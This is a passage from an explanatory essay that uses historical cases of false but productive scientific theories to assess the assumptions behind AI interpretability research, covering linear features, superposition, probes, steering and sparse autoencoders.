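| Caloric | Heat is a fluid whose amount never changes | Predicting how pressure changes the freezing point of water | Hardly at all for the number, but Carnot's proof did | Carnot's theorem, latent and specific heats | Joule's measurements of work turning into heat |
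| Phlogiston | Burning bodies release a special substance | Predicting that hydrogen turns a calx into metal | No | The grouping of burning, rusting, breathing and smelting | The weight that metals gain |
| Epicycles | Planets move on circles around a stationary Earth | Predicting the planets' positions | No, only the relative motions and distances | Relative sizes of orbits, observations, methods of calculation | For the circles, an error of 8 arcminutes in the direction of Mars |
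| Bohr atom | Electrons circle the nucleus | Calculating the spectral lines of hydrogen and ionised helium | No for those lines, disputed for the fine structure | Energy states, the frequency rule, Sommerfeld's formula | Ordinary helium and the effects of magnetic fields |
| Drude's metals | Electrons behave like an ordinary gas | Calculating the Lorenz number | Yes, because two errors cancelled | The formula for electrical conductivity | The heat capacity of metals |
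| Miasma | Foul air causes cholera | Farr's law of elevation | No for the general pattern | Sewers and the removal of filth | Snow's comparison of two water companies |

In most of these cases, the error came to light in a test quite unlike the theory's best-known success.

### Five ways to outlive a theory

Some results, such as James Thomson's figure for ice and Drude's formula for conductivity, lasted because the errors in the theories behind them made little or no difference to the results. Such a result is safe to use under the same conditions, and people can sometimes calculate where it will stop holding.

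Phlogiston theorists were right about how certain reactions are related but wrong about the substance involved. Such results hold wherever the same relations hold, but the false theory behind them is unreliable elsewhere.

Adding up circular motions outlasted Ptolemy's theory of the planets because the method can describe almost any repeating path, so its continued use is not evidence about how planets move.

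Drude's value for the Lorenz number was close because two large errors cancelled. Such cancellation is dangerous for anyone building on a result, because a theory can match many measurements and still be far off on the quantity needed next.

London's sewers remained useful after scientists abandoned the miasma theory, because building them was the right response whether cholera spread through bad air or contaminated water. Their success was a good reason to build more sewers, but it wasn't a reason to believe the miasma theory.

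A single theory can contain several kinds of results, as Drude's did, so asking how far to trust each result is more useful than asking how far to trust the whole theory.

### Selective realism

Selective realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos look for a more general explanation in the parts of a theory that produced its success. Psillos proposed that an assumption is essential to a prediction if the prediction does not follow without it and no other available assumption could replace it. In *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera* (2006), Lyons objects that the availability of a substitute is irrelevant to how the original assumption led to the prediction.

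In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers lists twenty cases in which a false theory or assumption led to a successful novel prediction. He thinks selective realists can answer some of them by showing that the prediction needed only a weaker claim, as in Alai's test. In others, the false belief inspired the work but played no part in the calculation.

His example of inspiration is a telescope lens. A simple lens bends each colour by a different amount, which puts coloured fringes around the image. Eighteenth-century lens makers noticed that people do not see such fringes and concluded that the lens and fluids of the eye cancel them out. They combined two kinds of glass to do the same, and it worked. But the brain removes the fringes, not the eye, so an exact copy of the eye would have failed. The lens makers succeeded because they based the details of their design on how glass bends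 light.

Selective realism explains much of the success in the table, since most of the results did not depend on the false part of the theory. It explains the Lorenz number less well, because Drude held no weaker belief about the speed and heat capacity of electrons that would have given him the number. As Pizzochero argues, coincidence must account for at least part of that success.

Even in hindsight, we sometimes cannot tell which part of a theory made it succeed. In the 1880s Gustav Kirchhoff calculated the pattern that light makes after passing through a hole in a screen. He assumed that the screen does not affect the light in the hole. Modern calculations show that this assumption is badly wrong, yet his predicted patterns are extremely accurate.

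Vickers and Juha Saatsi argued in 2011 that Kirchhoff's result depended on this false assumption. Vickers later withdrew the argument, because Kirchhoff may have needed only part of what he assumed. The physicist Geoffrey Brooker had suggested that the errors amount to fine ripples in the light, which die away before they reach the place where anyone measures the pattern. Vickers doubts that this saves selective realism, since Kirchhoff never thought of the light as a sum of ripples. But Brooker's suggestion is a good explanation of why the mistake did no harm, and it resembles the explanation for Thomson's ice.

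### Structural realism and Fresnel's equations

Structural realists believe a theory's equations, or the relations it describes, but not its account of what things are. John Worrall revived this view in 1989, using Fresnel's theory of light as his main example. Fresnel treated the ether as an elastic solid and used this idea to calculate how much light a surface such as glass reflects.

Suppose that a light wave of strength 1 strikes the glass at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle *t*. Call the strength of the reflected wave *r* and that of the wave inside the glass *s*. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's calculation goes like this:

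1. The ether on both sides of the surface moves together, so 1 + *r* = *s*.
2. No energy is lost. Fresnel assumed that the ether is equally stiff in air and glass but denser in glass, which gives sin *t* cos *i* (1 − *r*²) = sin *i* cos *t* *s*².
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives sin *t* cos *i* (1 − *r*) = sin *i* cos *t* (1 + *r*), and therefore

*r* = −sin(*i* − *t*)/sin(*i* + *t*).

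The energy reflected is proportional to *r*². At 45 degrees, ordinary glass reflects about 9 per cent of this light.

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, completed about forty years later, gives the same formula. Neuenschwander (2026), in *The Laws of Reflection, Refraction, and Relative Amplitudes*, derives such results from the conditions that electric and magnetic fields must satisfy at a surface. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + *r* = *s* again. The same condition on the magnetic field gives sin *t* cos *i* (1 − *r*) = sin *i* cos *t* *s*. Multiplying these two equations gives Fresnel's energy equation. Fresnel's relations between the waves were correct, although there was no vibrating solid.

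The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Worrall's conclusion that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Fresnel's own work also supports this. His formula for light that vibrates in the other direction is correct too, but it lets the ether move towards the surface by different amounts on each side, which would open a gap in a real solid. So Fresnel got the right answer partly by not treating the ether as a solid.

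Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, corrects the usual history. Maxwell and his followers kept believing in the ether until at least 1905 and did not replace it with a field that exists on its own. Wright also points out that Fresnel's laws hold only in particular circumstances, so even this favourite example of a lasting structure has limits.

Other equations, such as Farr's law of elevation, have lasted less well. In the 1760s Johann Titius proposed a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, now called the Titius-Bode law. If the Earth's distance is 10, the distances from Venus outwards are

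4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, with *n* = 0, 1, 2, ….

In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, whose distance is within about 2 per cent of 196, the next number on the list. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, very close to 28, a distance on the list where no planet was known. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 301, while the rule gives 388.

Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) gives a less clear-cut example. Francis Galton held that parents together contribute half of what a person inherits, grandparents a quarter, great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. The rule still gives correct averages for some traits in large populations. But in modern genetics the fractions do not describe how inheritance works, because grandparents contribute only through the parents. Stanford concludes that structural realists would need to say beforehand which equations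 describe the structure of the world, and in what sense, rather than just point to an old equation that turns up somewhere in later science.

### Stanford's objection from hindsight

The same problem affects selective realism. Modern physics makes it easy to say that the ether was unnecessary, but someone deciding what to trust today needs to know which parts of a current theory are unnecessary. Leading scientists have often been wrong about this.

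Maxwell wrote that while energy travels between bodies, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists." Lavoisier found it difficult to imagine the effects of heat without a material fluid. August Weismann, a German biologist, argued in 1892 that different cells of the body must receive different hereditary material, because otherwise they could not have different properties. In fact, nearly all the body's cells carry the same genes, but different cells use different genes.

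In *No Refuge for Realism*, Stanford (2002) argues that the available tests do no better. He thinks Kitcher's test would classify every assumption as unnecessary, and that the ether and caloric are counterexamples to Psillos's test.

Some replies do not meet the objection. *The Prospective Stance in Realism* (Votsis) describes one such reply, that the useful parts of an old theory reappear in its successor. This may be true, but nobody can check it until there is a successor. *Historical Inductions, Old and New* (Saatsi, 2015) argues that the conclusions of historical arguments against realism go beyond their evidence. That is a good reason not to distrust all of science, but it does not help sort the assumptions within a single theory.

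In *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, Peters accepts that people must be able to identify a theory's essential parts in advance. He proposes a "unification criterion" for identifying them by looking at the theory's successes together, not just one derivation at a time. In 1915, Bohr similarly put most trust in the assumptions that worked for many kinds of atoms.

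Vickers's first proposal was to start with a successful prediction and work backwards, keeping only what each step of the derivation needs. He admitted that it is unclear how much this would leave, and that it might be only the equations. The procedure also has a logical problem, because the claim that atoms behave as if they contained orbits gives the same predictions as the stronger claim that they do contain them. Unless something rules out such weaker substitutes, the procedure could remove every claim about what exists.

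In a later paper, Vickers asks the easier question of which assumptions a success does not support. Suppose someone thinks the load in a lift is 50 kilograms too heavy and correctly predicts that the lift will not move. The success supports the claim that the load is too heavy, but not the figure of 50 kilograms.

Bohr could have used the same reasoning to conclude that the spectral lines of ionised helium supported his energy states but not his orbits. He might still have believed in the orbits because he could not imagine fixed energies without them, but he could have recognised this as a separate and weaker reason.

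This answers much of Stanford's evidence. Maxwell, Lavoisier and Weismann described ideas they could not imagine doing without, but that does not show that a successful prediction depended on those ideas. A scientist can check whether it did by going through the derivation.

Vickers's method can identify some claims that a theory's success does not support, but a claim that passes the check may still be false. Carnot's proof needed the false assumption that heat is conserved, and Drude's number needed his false values.

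### False theories that left little behind

Historians and philosophers remember these six theories partly because they left something worth discussing. The six cases therefore can't show how often false theories produce lasting results, since they could be six out of ten false theories or six out of a thousand. Vickers's twenty cases have the same limitation, because he chose them for their successful predictions.

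Research on N-rays, by contrast, produced no lasting results. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation that made a faint spark slightly brighter. Dozens of other scientists reported seeing the effect, and Blondlot used an aluminium prism to measure the rays' wavelengths. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed the prism in the dark, but Blondlot went on reporting the same measurements. N-rays did not exist, and the laws and measurements from the work were worthless.

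Believers in caloric and phlogiston were studying real effects, such as ice melting and metals gaining weight when heated in air. A false theory of a real effect can still leave good measurements behind. Blondlot's measurements were useless, however precise they looked, because the effect he was measuring did not exist.

A false theory can also make a correct prediction without producing any other lasting result. In 1950 the writer Immanuel Velikovsky argued from ancient myths that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet that nearly hit the Earth a few thousand years ago. He concluded that Venus must still be hot. Most scientists expected it to be cold, but its surface is about 460 °C because its thick atmosphere traps heat. Vickers dismisses this novel prediction because it was so vague that any temperature above about 50 °C would have counted as a success.

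Nobody knows how many false theories produced lasting results as these did. Because such figures are generally lacking, the philosophers P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender conclude that people should stop arguing about whether science as a whole is true and consider theories case by case.

### Four signs people could have checked at the time

Four signs would have helped scientists judge whether a particular result would last before anyone had a better theory. The signs come largely from the same six cases, so they unsurprisingly fit those cases, and the exceptions are at least as informative.

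A result is more trustworthy if people can reach it by independent routes. Bohr derived the Rydberg constant in two ways. Both used energy states and the frequency rule, which lasted, but only one used the angular momentum rule, which was wrong. Agreement between routes is less convincing when they share a source of error. Many laboratories reported confirming N-rays, which don't exist, and most of them relied on people judging small changes in brightness by eye.

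Another good sign is that a result holds outside the conditions it was fitted to. Bohr's formula worked for ionized helium as well as hydrogen, and Farr's law of epidemics worked for cattle plague as well as smallpox. But such successes can mislead, as the Titius-Bode law and Drude's ratio show. A better test is to measure something that depends on the same quantities in a different way, as thermopower does for Drude's ratio.

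The third sign is that the result survives when someone removes the assumption they most doubt. James Thomson's calculation for ice passes this test because it hardly depends on the conservation of heat. But removing an assumption is different from correcting it. Einstein rejected a correct idea about the speed of electrons because it spoiled Drude's ratio. Vickers mentions that a derivation may survive if either of two assumptions is weakened, but not if both are. A result that fails this test may still be true, as Carnot's theorem was.

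Finally, the remaining errors should have no pattern. Careless measurements tend to scatter in both directions. But when Kepler put the centre of Mars's circle halfway between the Sun and the equant, the planet was alternately ahead of and behind its predicted place in successive quarters of its orbit, which suggested a fault in the model. Adjusting a model can remove such a pattern but leave the fault in place, as Kepler had found when he checked the distances in his earlier version.

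## Linear features and superposition: what interpretability assumes

Nobody can yet tell which results of interpretability research will last, but researchers can check which assumptions each result needs. These assumptions are easy to confuse because people call several of them the "linear representation hypothesis". In the basic version, each meaningful direction in a model's activation space represents a feature, such as whether a text is in French, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

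### Six claims under one name

Much interpretability research relies on some or all of the claims below. Each could be false even if most of the others were true.

| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Features are directions | A network might store a number as a position along a curve |
| People can read features out linearly | Features might overlap so much that only a more complicated calculation can separate them |
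| There are more features than dimensions (superposition) | A network might need few features and give each its own perpendicular direction |
| Few features are active at once | A single passage might activate thousands |
| Each feature has a meaning people can grasp | A direction might hold an intermediate result, such as a counter, that matches nothing in the text |
| Features account for everything the network computes | Some of the computation might not use feature directions at all |

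A linear readout multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Most probes work this way, and they can detect even a property that has no direction of its own. If a network arranged the twelve months in a circle, for example, a straight line across the circle would separate the summer months from the winter ones.

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith described and criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis, the view that people could break down everything important a network computes into linear features they can understand. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also credits Smith with distinguishing strong and weak versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version holds that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version holds only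 that they represent some features this way. Neither version implies that people can understand the features.

### Reading one feature among many

Suppose a network has *m* features. Feature *i* has strength *z*ᵢ and a direction **a**ᵢ of length 1. If features are directions, the activation is the sum

**x** = *z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₂**a**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**a**ₘ.

The simplest way to read feature 1 is to take the dot product of **x** with **a**₁, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results:

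**a**₁·**x** = *z*₁ + *z*₂(**a**₁·**a**₂) + … + *z*ₘ(**a**₁·**a**ₘ).

The first term is the strength we want, and the rest is interference from other features. Perpendicular directions do not interfere because their dot product is zero, but a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 of them. If a network has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

The interference can still be small. Take 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features, all of strength 1 and pointing in random directions:

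1. The dot product of two random directions averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√4096, or 1/64.
2. Each of the 40 active features adds one such number to the readout. About half are positive and half negative, so they partly cancel, and their total grows as √40 rather than 40.
3. The typical interference is therefore √40/64 = √(40/4096), or about 0.1.

An active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, with interference typically shifting each reading by 0.1. If we count a feature as present when it reads above 0.5, we will rarely count an inactive one by mistake. Even with a million inactive features, we should expect a false positive on only about one input in five. With 400 active features, however, the typical interference rises to 0.31, and we would wrongly count about 55,000 of the million as present on every input. Superposition therefore depends heavily on few features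 being active at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the best direction for reading a feature may not be the one in which the network stores it. Suppose a network stores *cat* along (1, 0) and *happy* along (0.6, 0.8). Reading *cat* along its own direction also picks up 0.6 times the amount of *happy*. Reading it along (1, −0.75) removes this interference, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But steering the network by adding (1, −0.75) to its activation would add about 1.6 units of *cat* and subtract about 0.9 units of *happy*.

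A good probe may therefore be a poor tool for steering. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that probe directions and steering directions are different kinds of mathematical object. If a matrix *A* changes the coordinates of the activations, a steering direction **v** becomes *A***v**, but a probe's weights **w** become (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ**w**. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

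### The toy model of 2022

The idea of superposition became popular through *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues published in 2022. They trained small networks to squeeze a long list of features **f** into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list:

reconstruction = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***f** + **b**).

Here the matrix *W* holds the direction of each feature, **b** is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

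For example, a network can store two features in a single number by adding the strength of one and subtracting the strength of the other. The number is positive if only the first feature is active and negative if only the second is. ReLU can then recover either feature by setting numbers with the wrong sign to zero. If both features are active, they cancel and the network loses them. If the features are independent and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000. If each is active on half of inputs, it happens on a quarter of them.

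Elhage and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rarely active. But they had built the features into the data, so their experiment could not show that large language models store features this way.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread quickly afterwards. Lee and colleagues found two new papers from 2022 that used it and 447 from 2025. Many of those papers assumed the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

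### How many features fit?

In 2026 mathematicians found much better estimates of how many features a network could store and read linearly. The number depends on whether the readout must work for every combination of active features or only for nearly all of them. In the table, *m* is the total number of features and *k* is the most that can be active at once.

| Type of readout | Must work for | Dimensions that are enough |
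|---|---|---|
| Any calculation | Every combination | proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) |
| Linear | Every combination | proportional to *k*² log *m* |
| Linear | Nearly all combinations | proportional to *k* log *m* |

The first result is about twenty years old and comes from the field of compressed sensing. Garg and colleagues proved the second, along with the fact that no linear method can do much better. The factor of *k*² arises because, in the worst case, the interference from all *k* features has the same sign, so none of it cancels. Each overlap must then be smaller than *ε*/*k* to keep the total error below *ε*, and the number of dimensions needed grows as one over the square of the permitted overlap.

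Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derived the third result by allowing for the cancellation that usually occurs. Suppose there are a million features, 40 are active, and each readout must be within 0.5 of its true value. Under Vompa's formula, 6,100 dimensions are enough for a 99 per cent chance of success with any given set of active features. The construction that Garg and colleagues use needs about 350,000 dimensions to guarantee success with every set.

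Because only the logarithm of *m* appears, a modest increase in dimensions makes room for many more features. This removes one possible objection to superposition, that large models could not fit enough features into their activations. But a guarantee for nearly all inputs may not help against someone who searches for the exceptions, for example to fool a probe. Vompa also notes that the type of network behind today's language models can in principle read out features non-linearly. A model could then use features packed too densely for any linear probe to find.

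Whether real models rely on superposition is a separate question. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measured the angles between the vectors that dozens of language models assign to tokens, the words and pieces of words they take as input. In many models, nearly all the pairs were close to perpendicular, which Guha considers consistent with superposition. But this is weak evidence that training put the arrangement to use, because the vectors start out random, and random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In another group of models, mostly smaller ones, the vectors were not close to perpendicular.

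### Word arithmetic, probes and steering

The first well-known evidence for linear features came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a point close to *queen*, as if a fixed direction led from male words to female ones. Such arithmetic turned out to be less reliable than this example suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, one widely used set of embeddings got 75 per cent of these analogies right on an early test but less than 30 per cent on a larger one. When Guha tried the same sum on a language model's embeddings, *queen* was among the 40 nearest tokens but not the nearest, even after he excluded tokens containing "king" or "woman".

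Probes have given stronger evidence that networks represent features linearly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello, and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from those of the opponent. The network represented the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers had expected.

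Probes have also found directions for the latitude and longitude of places and for the truth of statements. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

Steering tests this more directly. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Others have used directions to change how positive a model sounds or whether it refuses a request. These interventions show that the directions affect what the model does, which is good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis.

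The evidence for the strong version is patchier. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear rule links countries to their capitals inside two language models, but they found no such rule for companies and their chief executives. Linear rules appeared mainly for pairs that often occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues also describe a gap between theory and experiment that nobody has fully explained. The existing proofs that training favours linear features apply only to a network's last layer, but experimenters usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers.

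### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known challenge to the idea that features are one-dimensional. It found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. A circle needs two dimensions, and these can't be treated as two separate features because a point's horizontal and vertical positions on the circle depend on each other.

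They then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on it and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They concluded that the circles were the basic units of the calculation.

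Later experiments confirmed the circle of months but changed what it seems to mean. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. When they copied part of the activation from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The addition did use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The same 28 neurons helped to add months, days, hours and plain numbers.

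Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle of days might represent time continuously, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

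They also steered the model as it predicted an hour, such as when a train would leave on Wednesday. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model represented the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the arc between two days represented uncertainty, the activation should have moved along it. Instead it stayed near one day's direction and moved closer to the centre. They concluded that the model has seven separate states, arranged like the spokes of a wheel.

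Each spoke behaves much like a feature under the linear representation hypothesis, with its direction giving the day and its length giving the strength. Neighbouring spokes overlap unusually heavily, since seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are 51 degrees apart and neighbours have a dot product of 0.62. But a sentence usually names only one day, so a cutoff above 0.62 would still separate the days. The calendar therefore looks like a weaker counterexample than it did in 2024. Days are discrete, though, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous quantities such as colour.

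### Correlated words

A model may put days or months in a circle even if it has no use for the points in between. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that the circle probably comes from how often words appear together. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia, and trained a version of the 2022 toy model to compress these lists. The months formed a circle, although the network was not trained to do anything with dates. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and this pattern is enough to produce a circle.

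The experiment also shows that interference can carry useful information rather than just add noise. The toy network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" from the word's own direction alone. In 81 per cent of the passages that contained the word, interference from the other words improved the reconstruction. The names of the band members, for example, are good evidence that "Beatles" is also in the passage.

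Sharing evidence between related words is efficient, but it complicates probing. A readout for one feature may partly measure other features that usually occur with it. The readout could then do well on ordinary text but fail on an unusual combination, such as Vompa's example of Christmas in July. The earlier interference estimate of 0.1 does not cover this case because it is based on random directions.

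### Curves and onions

Counting is a harder case than the calendar because a count takes many values in order. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to determine whether the next word will fit. Its tokens vary in length, so it must count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Parts of the network then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

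The simplest form of the hypothesis is wrong here, because the length of the activation along a single direction does not give the count. The last step is still linear, since the network arranges its estimates so that a flat boundary separates the cases where it should start a new line from those where it should not. This is one of the best exceptions to the hypothesis, and Olah, one of its leading defenders, co-wrote the paper that documents it.

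Some small networks depart further from linearity. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that read a sequence of tokens one at a time and then repeat it. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 numbers in their internal state, used magnitude instead of direction to distinguish positions in the sequence. The researchers compared the result to the layers of an onion. Any straight line through an onion crosses several layers, so no direction isolates a single position.

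Networks with 128 or more numbers in their hidden state learned to give each position its own linear subspace. This fits Olah's remark that the question was still open for some very small models. The onion representation disproves the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weak evidence about large language models, which have much larger hidden states and a different design.

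### Why steering often fails

If a model represents a behaviour as a direction, adding that direction to its activations, which is called steering, should reliably produce more of the behaviour, but in practice it often doesn't. Researchers usually find the direction by averaging the differences between the model's activations on examples that show the behaviour and on matching examples that don't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this method with Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering worked on some of these sets but not others, and that it could push individual answers the wrong way.

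Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between matched examples pointed in similar directions. He explains this by proposing that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If he is right, this would count against the strong version of the hypothesis.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, suggest instead that steering may fail because researchers have estimated the direction badly, even though a good one exists. Across six newer models and 38 datasets, they measured the distance between the two groups of activations relative to the spread within each group. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steering success. In simulated activations that mixed a known direction with many others, the ratio also closely tracked how well the averaging method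 recovered the known direction.

The simulation can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because it was built on the assumption that each behaviour has a direction. Failed steering is therefore only moderate evidence against linear features. Using the same direction throughout a long exchange may also cause problems, since *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the representations can shift.

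### Do curved features count as linear?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a circle is still linear in an important sense, because it lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues accept this. They call their features linear because each lies in a small flat part of the space, and non-linear only because that part has more than one dimension. They proposed a revised hypothesis in which an activation is a sum of vectors from many such parts, some of them lines and others planes or larger. Yao and colleagues also agree that multi-dimensional features are compatible with linearity.

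The reply is reasonable, but it makes features harder to read and change. A researcher who knows the direction of a one-dimensional feature can read its strength and change it. With a curve, the researcher must also know how it bends and which points on it the network uses. Gupta and colleagues showed that this is easy to get wrong, since a smooth circle drawn through the seven days passes mostly through points that ordinary text does not produce.

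Calling a feature linear also requires a limit on the number of dimensions, chosen beforehand. Without one, every feature would count as linear, because every possible activation of a network with 4,096 dimensions lies in a flat space of 4,096 dimensions.

### What would refute the hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can refute the weak version, because a defender can say that any feature that turns out not to be a direction was not one of the "some" features the hypothesis was about. The strong version is easy to refute. If it requires every feature to be a single direction, the counting curve refutes it. If it also allows small planes and curved features, the counting curve is consistent with it, but the onion still refutes it unless it applies only to large models.

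To get something testable, Lee and colleagues propose naming one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. The researcher also chooses an acceptable error *ε*. The feature counts as linear in that setting if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* for which

average error of (*W***x** + *b*) ≤ *ε*.

A separate test is to change the representation and check whether the model's output changes as expected. On these terms, the Othello results no longer look like a failure rescued by a better description. With a required accuracy of 95 per cent, the claim about black and white pieces would have failed, and the claim about the player's and opponent's pieces would have passed.

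But each result covers very little. A feature that passes a test in one model may fail it in the next, so researchers would have to test it again before relying on it in a new model. Lee and colleagues point out that physicists do not have this problem, because the universe does not change overnight.

The hypothesis has survived partly by being redefined. The weak version has become as hard to refute as Priestley's later accounts of phlogiston. But the revision by Engels and colleagues is more like Bohr's correction for the moving nucleus, because it led to claims specific enough for others to test. Some of those claims failed, such as the suggestion that the circle of days represents continuous time, and researchers learned from the failures.

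The most convincing evidence against the revised hypothesis would be a feature that a large language model demonstrably uses and a non-linear probe reads well, but that no linear readout from a small part of the space can recover. Such features might exist unnoticed because, as the study of recurrent networks points out, researchers usually intervene only on linear features. The large number of known linear features is therefore a poor guide to how many non-linear ones there are.

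### Can a list of features explain everything?

Some researchers have hoped to check a model's safety by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. This would require something close to the strong feature hypothesis, because if a model can do something important without a feature that stands for it, an accurate list could still leave out something dangerous.

Smith gave a reason to expect this, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing any statement of how knights move. The rule may exist only in the combined effect of many small operations. Even if the program contained such a statement, some other part would have to apply it, so explicit statements cannot explain everything the program does. A language model might likewise pursue a goal without a feature for that goal.

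The experiments on months show a simpler gap between a model's features and its behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the wrong answer to questions such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of its activation from such questions into an addition problem, the model produced the correct sum (30 for the October question) in 63 per cent of trials. It had evidently added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. A researcher who found 30 among the active features would have learned something true about the calculation, but could not have told from it that the answer would be wrong.

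## Sparse autoencoders: testing a tool built on those assumptions

Probes can find only features that somebody has thought to look for, so researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the others. If features are directions, and only a few are active at once, the directions in an SAE's learned dictionary should be the model's features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small second network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a list of strengths **z**, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

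**z** = ReLU(*E***x** + **b**),

**x̂** = *D***z** + **c**.

Researchers call each entry of **z** a latent. The matching column of *D* is the latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Latents usually far outnumber the layer's dimensions, for example 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 dimensions.

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, **b** and **c** to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

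‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero, and *λ* sets its strength. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents.

The penalty distorts what the SAE learns. Suppose one feature is active with strength *s*, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. Training then minimises (*s* − *z*)² + *λz*, where *z* is the latent's activation. This gives *z* = *s* − *λ*/2, so the SAE underestimates every strength. Now suppose two features with perpendicular directions nearly always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2, but one latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same sum with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours merging them. Peng, Kleinberg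 and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to a person who sees the same tree by the same sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree".

Training produces latents without labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict which other passages activate the latent.

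Each step depends on an assumption:

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The encoder reads each latent with a weighted sum and a cutoff | A nearly linear calculation can read features out |
| Each latent has one direction | Features are one-dimensional |
| Most latents stay at zero | Few features are active at once |
| Researchers treat the dictionary as the model's own | No other dictionary fits about as well |
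| A language model writes the labels | Each feature has a meaning people can grasp |

### Why hopes were high

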